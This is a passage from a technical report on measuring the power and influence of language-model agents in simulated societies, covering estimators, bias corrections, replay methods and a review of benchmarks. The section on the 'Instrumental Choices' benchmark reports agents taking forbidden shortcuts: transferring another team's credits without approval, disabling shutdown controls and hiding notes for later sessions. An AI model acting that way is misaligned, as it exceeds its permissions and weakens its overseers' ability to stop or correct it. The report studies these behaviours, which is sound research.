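The same runs can yield both measures. If a goal's reward is 0 until the agent attains it and 1 in every round from then on, the variant of POWER for goals that don't yet hold is the average capability divided by $\gamma$. Adding impossible goals lowers this variant but not goal-attainment power. If the researcher adds seven to the trader's three goals, the average capability drops from 0.93 to 0.28, while goal-attainment power stays at 1.39 bits.

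An evaluator should use the same model when comparing positions and the same position when comparing models. Apart from sampling error, the resulting figure is a lower bound on what the position allows, since a more capable agent might attain goals that the tested agent misses.

### Which goals to include

The list of goals raises the wallpaper problem again. If the researcher replaces the goal of joining an alliance with ten slightly different versions, each with a capability of 0.9, the trader's power rises from 1.39 to 3.31 bits even though its situation hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals have more variations than others and that some are much broader. They suggest treating every state as a goal instead, but in a text environment this would make every new phrasing a new goal.

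The researcher can reduce this problem by grouping goals by subject, such as money, alliances and information, and giving each group the same total weight. She should write the list before she sees any results and use it for every agent and checkpoint she compares. She can then repeat the calculation, leaving out one group at a time, to see how much the ranking depends on each group. If the list is too long to test in full, she can test a random tenth of the goals and multiply the sum by ten.

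Some goals come true whatever the agent does. If ten goals on the list are certain to be satisfied soon anyway, they contribute almost as much as ten goals that the agent can attain only through its own efforts. To detect this, the program can check every run against every goal on the list, not just the assigned one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a useful statistic from such a check. Let $p$ be the share of runs that attain the assigned goal, and $q$ the share of all goals on the list that an average run satisfies. If every goal is assigned equally often, the mutual information between the goal and what happens is at least

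$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Suppose there are four goals, agents attain the assigned one in 90 per cent of runs, and an average run satisfies 1.2 of the four. Then $q$ is 0.3 and the bound is 1.15 bits, out of a possible 2. If agents attained the assigned goal in only 30 per cent of runs, with $q$ unchanged, the bound would be 0, because assigning a goal would make it no more likely to be satisfied.

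### Refusals and wording

A model may refuse a goal such as bankrupting another agent, or make only a half-hearted attempt. Both definitions count either response as a failure, because they depend on what the agent does. This is correct if the researcher wants to know what this agent would attain in its present form, but misleading if she wants to know what an agent with fewer scruples could attain from the same position. She should count open refusals separately and also calculate the result without the goals that any of the agents refused, though half-hearted attempts are harder to detect.

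An agent's success can depend as much on how a goal is worded as on the goal itself. If an agent always succeeds with one phrasing and never with another, its average capability is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the sum when squared. Squaring the result for each phrasing before averaging would add 0.5 instead. Averaging first makes sense if the researcher treats wording as another source of chance. Using only the best phrasing comes closer to what the agent could do, but the best of many noisy results is usually too high.

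The goal must also be private at the start, since Heitzig and Potham assume in their definition that others don't know it. If the agent then tells others its goal and they help or obstruct it, the measurement should include their response, because it results from the agent pursuing the goal.

### Errors from a small number of runs

Squaring an estimated success rate makes it too high on average, because chance successes add more to the square than chance failures subtract. Without discounting, if the true rate is $C$ and the researcher makes $n$ runs, the average of the squared estimate is

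$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{C}^2] = C^2 + \frac{C(1-C)}{n}$$

For a true rate of 0.5 and five runs, the error is 0.05, so a goal that should contribute 0.25 contributes 0.30. Goals that always or never succeed have no error, so the bias can distort comparisons. For example, an agent that always achieves each of five goals and an agent that achieves each of twenty goals half the time both have 2.32 bits. With five runs per goal, the second agent would appear to have about 2.56.

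Replacing $(x/n)^2$ with $x(x-1)/(n(n-1))$, where $x$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs, removes the bias from the sum. Three successes in five runs then contribute 0.30 rather than 0.36. Taking the logarithm introduces a smaller error in the other direction, which shrinks with more goals and runs.

The estimate still has random error. In the trader's case, with twenty runs for each uncertain goal before and after the rumour, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.18 bits, which is small enough to detect a loss of 0.8 bits. With five runs it would be about 0.36 bits, and the loss would be hard to tell from chance. Testing a hundred goals with twenty runs each requires 2,000 restarts for one agent at one checkpoint, and all the other agents have to run in every restart.

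### Power in MACHIAVELLI

Existing benchmarks do not measure the power an agent has. In MACHIAVELLI (2023), an early example, agents play text-based games in which the effects of each action are annotated. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark measures power through physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and influence on social status. It adds up the scores and averages them over several runs of the same policy.

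MACHIAVELLI comes closer to measuring power sought and exercised than power held, because its annotations describe the path the agent took and not the options it had. In the door example, an agent that opens one door would get the same score whether it had one door or ten to choose from. The formula also gives the four sources equal weight, so the result depends on the scale used for each.

### Shortcuts in "Instrumental Choices"

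A more recent benchmark, from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), measures only what agents seek. It tests whether agents take forbidden shortcuts that would help them complete a task. Its seven office-like tasks each include files, tools, written policies and an official procedure. In one, a team is about to exceed its cloud budget. The agent is allowed to scale down services or request an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without approval. In others, the shortcut is to disable shutdown controls or to hide notes for future sessions.

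Each task has eight variants. Ten models each attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs, and programs checked the resulting files and system states. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows how these cases were distributed, with some counts calculated from the percentage differences in the paper.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
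| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rules | 14 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, while raising the stakes had none. Agents took the shortcut 17 times in one of the two variants that permitted it and once in the other, which suggests that they took it because it was useful and not merely because it was allowed. The overall rate includes these 18 permitted cases, so it is not a rate of rule-breaking. Without the two permissive variants, the rate is 68 in 1,260, or 5.4 per cent.

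How often agents took the shortcut varied greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they accounted for two-thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to get the task done in 83. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests, which is more consistent with agents trying to finish a job than with agents accumulating power.

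The blocked variant also shows that a success rate alone can't measure what a position allows. Agents completed 98.9 per cent of valid runs when the official route was open and 12.0 per cent when it was blocked. Part of this drop reflects restraint. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A goal-sampling estimate would assign GPT-5.5 less power in that position, although it had the same transfer tool. Other failures may reflect a lack of skill, since agents also had to work out how to get around the block.

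The benchmark does not show whether a shortcut increased the agent's power in the formal sense. Moving credits might only keep the assigned task from failing, whereas disabling shutdown controls might keep many other goals achievable. A researcher could test this by saving checkpoints just before and just after the shortcut, then having the agent attempt the same sample of goals from each.

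## What have simulations of language-model societies measured so far?

No published study appears to have calculated empowerment, POWER or goal-attainment power for the agents in a society simulation. Twelve searches of the preprint server arXiv on 5 December 2026 found none, although they would have missed work not posted there. Song and colleagues estimated effective empowerment for language-model agents, but for one agent at a time. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive lists of human goals from what large language models have learned, but their measure applies to people living alongside an AI system.

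*Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest attempt, though it studies a chain of language-model agents that carry out statistical analyses, not a society. One agent selects a method, others write the code, and a program runs it. The paper defines "system empowerment" as the mutual information between the selected method and the result, so it describes how faithfully the chain carries out a decision, not how much power any agent in it has.

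Their experiments measure rewards and mismatches instead of bits. The code used a different method from the selected one in two of the three runs without checks between the agents, and in none of the three runs with them. Because the selecting agent chose the same method in all six runs, an estimate of system empowerment from these runs alone would be 0 bits with or without the checks.

### Energy and money

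Most society simulations record what agents own. In *The Energy Society*, five agents running small models spend energy on every token they generate and stop when they have none left. A model call costs

$$C = 0.015 \cdot T \cdot \sqrt{S}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost 30 units for a model of size 4 and 45 for a model of size 9. Agents earn energy by answering multiple-choice questions, which pay 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Wrong answers pay nothing.

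When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days in every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14.0 and 5.2 days on average. The larger models ran out sooner partly because they were charged more energy per token and partly because they generated more tokens. When the charge no longer depended on model size, the two larger models still used the most energy, but no agent ran out.

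Energy is a means to power, but the amount an agent holds is a poor measure of its immediate options. An agent with 3,000 units can choose from the same twelve questions as an agent with 300. The agent with more energy can survive more failures, which affects its POWER or empowerment only if the horizon covers several days.

An agent with no energy can't act until another agent donates some, so any agent with enough energy to donate has power over it. In the competitive version, no agent used this power. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, one of the small agents spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations, and agents sometimes ran out of energy after helping others. In another experiment, agents could give up a little to cancel the reward for a question. This gave every agent some power over the others' earnings, but only one agent used it, four times in all.

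*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) reports wealth inequality, how long agents keep their rank and how often they move between wealth groups. At every scale tested, the agents earned money and did not spend it. Removing their memory changed inequality by only 0.4 per cent. Switching to another model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered median wealth by 22.9 per cent and raised mobility by 62.4 per cent. It also more than doubled the failure rate of economic tool calls, so some of the extra mobility may have come from mistakes.

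Wealth records don't show whether an agent is unwilling to spend its money or unable to. Suppose a simulated town has three agents, each of which will settle permanently into one situation. A merchant has 900 coins, but the council has banned everyone from trading with it, so it can only stay at home. A farmer with 90 coins can choose among three occupations, and a messenger with 10 coins can choose among seven. If the rewards of these situations are independent and uniform, the messenger has the most power and the merchant the least, which is the reverse of their ranking by wealth.

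| Agent | Share of money | Possible situations | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 90% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Farmer | 9% | 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Messenger | 1% | 7 | 0.88 | 2.81 |

If the ban were temporary, the merchant's coins might eventually give it more choices than the others have. A measure with a long enough horizon could then rank the merchant first.

### What a role allows

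Assigned roles affect power more directly, because they determine what an agent can do and what it knows when it acts. Borah's games separate these two effects. In the "boss" game, the fourth agent sees what three workers took from the common pool but has the same 30-dollar limit as they do. A king can also take everything that remains, and in the last version it can misreport the size of the pool. The table shows how much the share of runs lasting all twelve rounds fell, on average, compared with the symmetric game.

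| Game | Fall, six models | Fall, eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | 53.3% | 34.5% |
| King | 76.7% | 72.7% |
| King who can misreport | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Borah doesn't calculate empowerment, but the rules are simple enough to calculate it by hand. Suppose the three workers take 15 dollars each from a full pool, leaving 75. The boss can take any multiple of 3 up to 30, which gives it eleven choices. Six of these let the pool refill to its maximum of 120, and the other five each lead to a different amount, so the boss can produce only six different pools for the next round. Its empowerment over the pool is $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits. A king in the same position has 26 choices and can produce 18 different pools, including an empty one, so its empowerment is 4.17 bits.

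A worker also has 2.58 bits if the other three agents take 15 dollars whatever it does. But the boss moves last, so it can cancel the worker's choice. If the boss always takes exactly enough to leave 60 dollars, the pool refills to 120 regardless of what the worker took, and the worker has 0 bits even though it can choose from the same actions as the boss.

Borah measures dominance by the leader extraction rate, the share of the remaining money that the boss or king takes each round. Across the eleven models, this rate correlated at −0.86 with the number of rounds the pool survived. Part of this correlation follows from the rules, since taking more leaves less to regrow. GPT-5 took almost the same average share as boss (37.3 per cent) and as king (37.5 per cent), but the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run with a boss and only 3.8 rounds on average with a king. The average can be misleading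 because it doesn't show when the leader took the money or how much the others had left.

A collapse also does not show that the agents were unable to prevent it. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 questions about sustainable withdrawals, but its pool collapsed after one round in every run of the king game.

In workplace systems, roles usually come with permissions. *AuthorityLens* (2026) proposes a measure of who can authorise an outcome. An agent's authority is the largest share it has in any of the smallest groups that can together authorise the outcome. If two agents must both approve a payment, each has authority 1/2. If either can approve it alone, each has authority 1, because giving one agent a permission doesn't make the other's permission less useful. The *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide credit among the members of a group, would give each agent 1/2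 in both cases.

Like empowerment, this measure describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. However, it covers only formal permission for a particular outcome. An agent that approves every payment a colleague suggests has full authority over payments, although the colleague makes the decisions.

### Who gets followed

Authority can also arise without assigned roles. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 agents for 30 rounds. Two clans had six members each, and the other six agents had no family ties. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3, with five runs for each of two conditions: one where all agents had similar skills, and one where each group specialised in a different good.

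In each round, the agents form communities based on how close they feel to one another. They make proposals and discuss who should produce what, but nobody can enforce a proposal. Each agent then decides for itself how to divide its labour among three goods. The community pools its output and shares it according to its members' preferences.

Ji and colleagues measure an agent's authority by how often others adopt its proposals. The number of proposals an agent made strongly predicted its authority, with regression coefficients of 0.82 for similar skills and 0.78 for complementary skills. Neither how much it communicated nor how much utility it had accumulated had a robust independent effect. This is further evidence against using message counts or wealth to measure power, although pooling also limits how much an agent can gain from being productive.

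The link between proposals and authority may be partly automatic, because an agent that proposes nothing can't have a proposal adopted. Adoption also doesn't show that the proposal changed anyone's behaviour. The agents soon settled into a division of labour that barely changed afterwards. If an agent then proposes continuing as before, the others will appear to follow it, as the Senate appeared to follow Dahl's chameleon. The score therefore measures deference at most. To measure power over others, a researcher would have to rerun the round without the proposal.

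An agent's authority also depended on which agents it was addressing. When agents had similar skills, 34.2 per cent of proposals stayed within a clan and 34.3 per cent passed between clan members and unaligned agents, but only 6.9 per cent passed from one clan to the other. A single authority score per agent could hide that a clan's leader has hardly any authority over the other clan.

*The Energy Society* has stronger evidence of influence, because it includes an experiment without recommendations. Removing the discussion phase raised the number of times per run that several agents attempted the same question from 12.8 to 21.0 in the competitive version and from 8.6 to 21.4 in the cooperative version. More agents were still active without the discussion, which explains part of the increase. The comparison shows that recommendations affected behaviour but doesn't show whose recommendations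 mattered.

Other simulations record an agent's position in a network. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents choose whom to work with, so researchers can see whether well-connected agents attract more connections. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) counts lasting contacts in populations of 50 agents. Agents in the reference setup had 3.2 lasting partners on average and devoted 58 per cent of their contact with these partners to one of them. Agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash had 39 lasting partners and devoted 5 per cent of this contact to the most frequent one.

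A large network gives an agent more ways to pass on information. But the difference between 3 and 39 partners reflects the models' tendency to interact as much as what their positions allow. Counting partners also doesn't show whether contact changes any agent's behavior.

The Shapley value comes closer to measuring an agent's effect, because it compares how groups perform with and without that agent. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents of different sizes propose strategies for a task and score each other's proposals. Without a shared memory, the largest agent had the highest Shapley value for every type and difficulty of task, even where the system selected other agents more often. It also helped by scoring the other agents' proposals. The Shapley value measures contribution, so it can be high even for an agent with only one possible action, whose empowerment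 is always 0 bits.

### Influence between agents, in bits

*Transfer entropy* measures how much one agent's past reduces uncertainty about another's next action, beyond what the other agent's own past reveals:

$$T_{A \to B} = H(B_{t+1} \mid B_{\text{past}}) - H(B_{t+1} \mid B_{\text{past}}, A_{\text{past}})$$

If A sets its switch by tossing a coin each round and B copies the setting a round later, transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit. But it is also 1 bit if both agents follow the same random news bulletin and A receives it a round earlier. Transfer entropy is therefore evidence of power over another agent only if the researcher can rule out such common causes.

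*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) extends the idea to text. A language model predicts a person's next message twice, once with the other person's earlier messages visible and once with them hidden. The difference in log-likelihood is the *semantic transfer entropy*. The method was designed for conversations such as people's chat logs, but it might work better for language-model agents. A researcher could predict agent B's message using the same model and prompt that produced it, so hiding agent A's messages would change what B actually reads. The result would be close to a causal effect, though it would miss any influence A had through other agents' replies.

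*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses a simpler comparison. It measures how a model writes when paired with another model, then subtracts the same measurement taken when the model talks to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku strongly affected how often its partners used bold type, referred to themselves as AI and tried to end the conversation, but its effect on the meaning of what they wrote was less complete. Like Dahl's measure, this compares behaviour under two conditions. It can show influence over style, but a model may change its partner's formatting without changing the partner's decisions.

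Agents can hold influence jointly. *Information decomposition* divides what several agents' actions reveal about an outcome into three parts: what any one of the actions would reveal by itself, what only one particular action reveals, and what the actions reveal only in combination, called *synergy*. In the switch example with both agents tossing coins, neither switch alone reveals A's room, so the whole bit is synergy and can't be credited to either agent.

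*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this method to groups of ten agents. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group tries to make the sum match a hidden target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises the results. Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment. Instructions to think about the other agents made the group's behaviour more stable, and performance improved only when synergy and alignment occurred together. These figures describe how well a group is integrated. Two groups could have the same synergy even if only one of them contained an agent that could ruin the result.

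Information can also measure what agents know. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), three agents running Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for 40 rounds. Each had a sensor that reported on the same hidden fact, which was equally likely to be true or false. One agent's sensor was always right, another's was wrong 10 per cent of the time and the third's was wrong 25 per cent of the time, so their readings carried 1, 0.531 and 0.189 bits of information respectively. In at least four of five markets, the best-informed agent ended up with nearly all the money.

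Qian tested a theory which predicts that the difference between the growth rates of two agents' wealth equals the difference in their information, measured in nats. The best-informed agent's wealth should therefore grow by about 38 per cent per round relative to the second agent's, or more than 400,000-fold over 40 rounds. When Qian asked agents for their probabilities directly, the prediction held to within 0.05 nats. However, it must hold exactly for any agent that calculates probabilities correctly and bets accordingly, so the experiment mainly shows that the model can do this. In another market, two agents with identical information did not end up equally rich.

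The sensor with a 10 per cent error gives the bettor 0.531 bits, which equals the empowerment of an agent facing two doors with a 10 per cent error. The formula is the same, but the information flows in opposite directions. The bettor can profit from what it learns about the world but cannot change the fact it bets on, while the agent at the doors changes which room it enters.

Qian's other experiment suggests that influence in a group can be highly uneven. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position offered the highest ordinary reward, another offered a separate bonus, and agents also gained from being in the same place as their neighbours. In all 72 runs, the agents gathered together. As the bonus increased, the group switched position abruptly once the bonus exceeded the highest ordinary reward. When the two were close, where the group went depended on chance. The method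 in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which estimates control from the effects of very small pushes, would be misleading here because a small push might have no effect while a slightly larger one could move the whole group.

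## What stands in the way of computing these measures in such simulations?

Suppose a researcher simulates a town in which ten language-model agents trade, exchange messages and vote on rules. She wants to know how much control one of them, a trader, has at round 20 over the next ten rounds. She plans to measure its empowerment in five steps:

1. Choose the outcomes that count, such as whether the trader ends up with at least 50 dollars.
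2. Save a checkpoint of the simulation at round 20.
3. Restart from the checkpoint, force the trader to take one of five first actions, and let the simulation run for ten rounds.
4. Repeat this many times for each action and count how often each outcome follows.
5. Turn the counts into probabilities and calculate the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for language-model agents. The closest precedent is Yang and colleagues' procedure, which restarts a small grid from a given state, forces each first action in turn and counts where an agent ends up. A few numbers describe the whole grid, and restarting it takes almost no computation. The town is harder to describe and to restart.

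### Choosing the outcomes

If the researcher records only the town's money, goods and rules, she misses what the agents remember and believe. Suppose the trader tells everyone that the baker cheats, and several agents decide to stop buying bread. The researcher's records won't show any effect of the trader's message until those agents next need bread.

She could instead record everything, including all the agents' memories and messages, but no two runs would end in the same state, so counting would fail as it does with freely worded text. With forty runs for each of the five actions, the estimate would be $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, even if the trader had no influence.

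She can avoid this problem by writing a short description of the outcome alone. She doesn't have to describe the starting state, because she restores it whole. The description works much like the sensor in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. Three yes-or-no questions, which together allow eight outcomes, might be enough: whether the trader has at least 50 dollars, whether it belongs to the largest alliance, and whether the town has a sales tax.

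To include beliefs, she can ask the other nine agents at the end of each run whether they would trade with the trader, and record whether most say yes. Asking at the end doesn't affect the run and takes only nine model calls. But agents may not do what they say, so she should let some runs continue and compare the agents' answers with their actions.

A short description also hides effects. If the trader can decide which of its neighbours goes bankrupt, none of the three questions will reveal it. Adding questions helps, but it increases the error from chance. When the actions have no effect at all, the mutual information calculated from $N$ runs, with $a$ equally common actions and $m$ equally likely outcomes, is still on average about

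$$\frac{(a-1)(m-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

bits. For 200 runs, five actions and eight outcomes, this is 0.10 bits. A fourth question doubles the number of outcomes and raises the error to 0.22 bits. Searching for the best distribution of actions, as the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm does, increases it further. The researcher can estimate the error by shuffling the outcomes among the actions at random and repeating the calculation.

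### Restarting the town

A checkpoint has to contain the state of the town, every agent's prompt and memories, any undelivered messages, the order of turns and the state of the program's random number generator. If the researcher restores the trader's money but not its memory, the trader will start round 20 with a memory of a sale it made in round 24.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a language model can repair another agent's failed run by replacing one action. Before changing anything, they restore the run by repeating all its recorded actions from the beginning and check that every observation matches the original byte for byte. Repeating the actions is enough because their environment, the simulated back office of an online retailer, is deterministic and contains a single agent.

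With several agents, the language models' answers have to be repeated too. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample*, record every request the agents make to a model or tool, along with the answer. On a restart, their program returns the recorded answers up to the chosen point, as long as each new request matches the record. After that point, the models and tools answer live. The researcher has to reset, isolate or restore any outside state that matters.

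Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent frameworks. A restart led to the same failure 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent when they reran the whole task. All three restarts led to the same failure in 52.4 per cent of cases, compared with 41.4 per cent for three full reruns. The runs were not repeatable even though the models' temperature was set to zero, which in principle makes a model always choose its most probable next word.

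The measure concerns probabilities, so the continuations don't have to be identical, and fixing the random seed can cause an error. Suppose B in the switch example sets its switch by tossing a coin that A can't see, so A has 0 bits. If every restart uses the same seed, B's coin always lands the same way, and A's forced switch appears to determine the room's state. The estimate is then 1 bit, which is what A would have if it could see the coin. Averaging separate estimates from many seeds also gives 1 bit. The researcher must vary the seed and pool the outcomes before calculating the estimate.

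She can still make the comparison between actions less noisy by using the same forty seeds for each action. *CAMO* (2026), a framework for finding causes in simulations of language-model agents, compares pairs of runs this way, holding all other randomness fixed. The benefit probably fades after a few rounds, once the agents in the two runs are reading different messages.

Outside services are harder to handle, because restoring the town to round 20 doesn't restore the websites or databases its agents use. *AgentCheck* (2026) records the real responses of an agent's tools once, then replays them with exactly one changed. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests, but a trader that takes a different first action may look up a price that wasn't recorded. Building a copy of the service inside the simulation is safer, but somewhat less realistic. A hosted language model is also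 an outside service, and its provider may change or withdraw it between the original run and the restart. Open-weight models avoid this problem, though they may be weaker than the agents the researcher wanted to study.

Researchers should also check how restarting a run affects its outcome by itself. Canale and Soulis compare every replacement action with a placebo, in which they restart the run at the same step with the agent's original action. When they chose the step at random, 27.7 per cent of the placebo runs succeeded, although the original runs had all failed. A researcher who compared a replacement action only with the original run would mistake such recoveries for an effect of the action.

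Canale and Soulis kept only the 103 of 143 candidate runs whose outcome was stable. This suits a test of repairs, but a researcher measuring power should not copy it. The trader may have the most influence when the outcome could go either way, so she needs more continuations from those moments. Stability also changes within a run. When Canale and Soulis took the failed runs they had kept and restarted them at the first irreversible action, only 3.5 per cent succeeded, far fewer than when they restarted them at random steps.

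### Hidden goals

The researcher should force actions rather than rely on the log of the original simulation, because the log can show control that A doesn't have. In the switch example, suppose B moves last, knows which room A wants and always delivers it. If A presses "up" when it wants room 1 and "down" when it wants room 2, and the two goals are equally common, the log shows 1 bit of apparent control although the switch has no effect.

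The error arises because A's action reveals A's goal. Among the runs in which A pressed "up" are all those in which it wanted room 1, and none of the others. If $g$ is the goal, the log gives the probability

$$P(s' \mid a) = \sum_g P(g \mid a)\,P(s' \mid a, g)$$

whereas the effect of the action is

$$P(s' \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(s' \mid a, g)$$

Here $\text{do}(a)$ means that the researcher sets the action herself. The formulas differ only in the weight of each goal. If she picks A's action at random, the action carries no information about the goal, and the first formula becomes the second. A then enters room 1 in half the runs after either "up" or "down", so the estimate is 0 bits. The same reasoning applies to any other hidden cause, such as a rumour that both agents have heard, and she doesn't have to know what the causes are.

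Even if the log recorded the goals, it would not be enough to compute these measures. A different B that doesn't know A's goal and obeys the switch, sending A to room 1 after "up" and to room 2 after "down", would produce exactly the same log as this B.

| Estimate of A's control (bits) | B knows A's goal | B obeys the switch |
|---|---|---|
| From the log, all runs together | 1 | 1 |
| From the log, separately for each goal | 0 | 0 |
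| With A's action set at random | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the log by goal gives 0 bits in both cases, because A always presses the same way for a given goal. No calculation on the log can distinguish the two simulations. For the same reason, the estimator EELMA, which works from recorded runs, can count what an action reveals as something the action causes. EELMA could still be useful if the researcher trained it on restarts with randomised actions.

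The example also exceeds a bound proved by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. Under their theorem, the course of events can't reveal more bits about an agent's goal than the agent's empowerment, if empowerment covers whole trajectories and lets the agent react to what it sees. Here the room reveals A's goal completely, which is 1 bit, while A's empowerment is 0. The bound doesn't apply because the theorem assumes that the other agent has no access to the goal, so that the goal can affect events only through A's own actions. Agents in a society simulation often violate this assumption by telling each other what they want.

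If B knows A's goal because A told it, the result depends on whether the checkpoint comes before or after A's message. After the message, A's switch has no effect. Before the message, A can still choose which room to ask for, and a researcher who randomises the message finds that A has 1 bit of control through what it says.

### Forcing an action

An agent in a grid has a handful of possible actions, but the trader can write any message. The researcher can sample the trader's next action from its model a hundred times without carrying any of them out, group similar answers and choose one from each group. She should also add some actions that the trader would not choose by itself, because empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Apart from sampling error, testing five actions gives only a lower bound on empowerment, because the trader's strongest move may be a message that nobody thought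 of.

She also has to decide how to make the trader act. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) distinguishes forcing an action from editing the agent's history, replacing a tool's result or swapping the model. Forcing an action changes one step, while an added instruction such as "sell your shop" stays in the prompt and may affect everything the trader does later. But a forced action can look odd to the trader, because its memory contains no reason for it.

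After the forced action, the trader goes back to pursuing its own goal and may undo it. If it sells its shop in round 20 and buys it back in round 21, the sale has no effect on the final outcome, although the trader could have stayed without a shop. Forcing its actions in all ten rounds would avoid this, but with five possible actions per round, there are almost ten million sequences. A compromise is to give the trader one of a few plans at the start, such as "leave the alliance and save money", and treat the choice of plan as the action. The estimate then also depends on how well the trader carries out plans, as it does when a researcher samples goals.

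### Other agents that react and adapt

The other nine agents will respond to what the trader does. The researcher has to decide how much to let them respond, and that decision changes what the researcher is measuring.

| What the other agents do | Question |
|---|---|
| Repeat their recorded actions | What could the trader change if nobody reacted? |
| React as their present prompts and memories lead them to | What can the trader change from this moment on? |
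| Adapt over many runs to the trader's new behaviour | What control would the trader keep once the others expected it? |

In the switch example, suppose B moves last and always sends A to room 2. In the recorded run, A's switch was down, so B left its own switch up. If B repeats that action whatever A does, A's switch determines the room, and A has 1 bit of empowerment. If B can react to A's choice, A ends up in room 2 either way and has 0 bits.

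Repeating recorded actions works for switches but hardly for conversation, where an agent would accept an offer that the trader never made or answer a question that nobody asked. For language-model agents, the natural choice is usually to freeze each agent's way of responding, meaning its model and instructions, while letting its actions vary. Yang and colleagues similarly keep the policies of the user and the bystander fixed when they evaluate an assistant. They leave bystanders that adapt to repeated disempowerment for future work.

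An agent can lose control once others learn how it uses that control. Suppose B at first treats A's switch as a request and obeys, which gives A 1 bit of control. After a dozen runs, B notices that A's requests always cost it money and starts to ignore them, so A has 0 bits. A measurement from one checkpoint gives 1 bit, because B sees a single unusual action and has no reason to expect more.

In Heitzig and Potham's definition of power, people adapt to what an AI system has done in the past but do not choose a best response to its policy, which they cannot observe. Agents in a simulation restarted from a checkpoint behave in much the same way if the horizon is long enough for them to learn from experience. But the definition averages over all the goals that the others might have, whereas a restart keeps the goals they have at the checkpoint.

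Measuring the trader's control after the others have fully adapted takes much more computation. The researcher would have to run the town repeatedly with the trader's new behaviour and carry the others' memories over from run to run. If they need twenty runs to adapt, each measured continuation takes up to twenty times as much computation. The others may also settle into different arrangements each time, in which case there is no single figure for the trader's control.

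### Persuasion and delegation

Much of what the trader can do depends on what others do for it later. It might persuade the baker in round 21 to propose a tax in round 35, or ask a friend to buy a rival's shop. A ten-round horizon misses the tax. The log records the purchase as the friend's action, but the procedure still credits the trader if the outcomes include who owns the shop.

A longer horizon would include the tax, but most effects become harder to detect over time. Suppose the trader can set a rule to one of two values, and in each later round there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody reverses it. The trader's control over the rule is 0.53 bits after one round, 0.32 after two, 0.08 after five and less than 0.01 after ten. The five-round figure is already smaller than the 0.10 bits that chance alone produced with 200 runs and eight outcomes. The researcher can report several horizons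 from the same runs by recording the outcomes at more than one round.

She can also look for influence in the other agents' next decisions, before it affects the world. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds up the mutual information between one agent's action and the next decision of each other agent. This sum can exceed the information the action could convey. If the trader tosses a coin to recommend one of two candidates and three agents vote as recommended, the sum is 3 bits, although the recommendation contains only 1. The sum also does not measure whether the decisions matter, so the researcher needs the outcomes as well.

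Agents may influence one another through channels that the researcher doesn't record, such as notes in shared files, posts on a message board outside the simulation, or the prices they ask.

An unrecorded channel also contaminates restarts with information from the original run. If agents posted on an outside board in rounds 20 to 30, the posts will still be there when the researcher restarts the town from round 20, and the agents can read about rounds they haven't reached yet. To prevent this, the researcher can run the town without outside access and save every file that agents can write to as part of the checkpoint. This rules out simulations that use the live internet.

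### The cost

Extending the measurement to all ten agents at twenty checkpoints, with five first actions and forty continuations each, takes

$$10 \times 20 \times 5 \times 40 = 40{,}000 \text{ runs}$$

If each agent calls its model three times per round, ten rounds with ten agents take 300 calls, for a total of 12 million. At 2,000 tokens per call, the models would process 24 billion tokens. The result would still be rough, because with forty continuations, the estimated probability of an outcome that follows an action half the time has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

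Smaller designs give up some of the information.

| Design | Runs | Model calls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 40,000 | 12 million | Cost |
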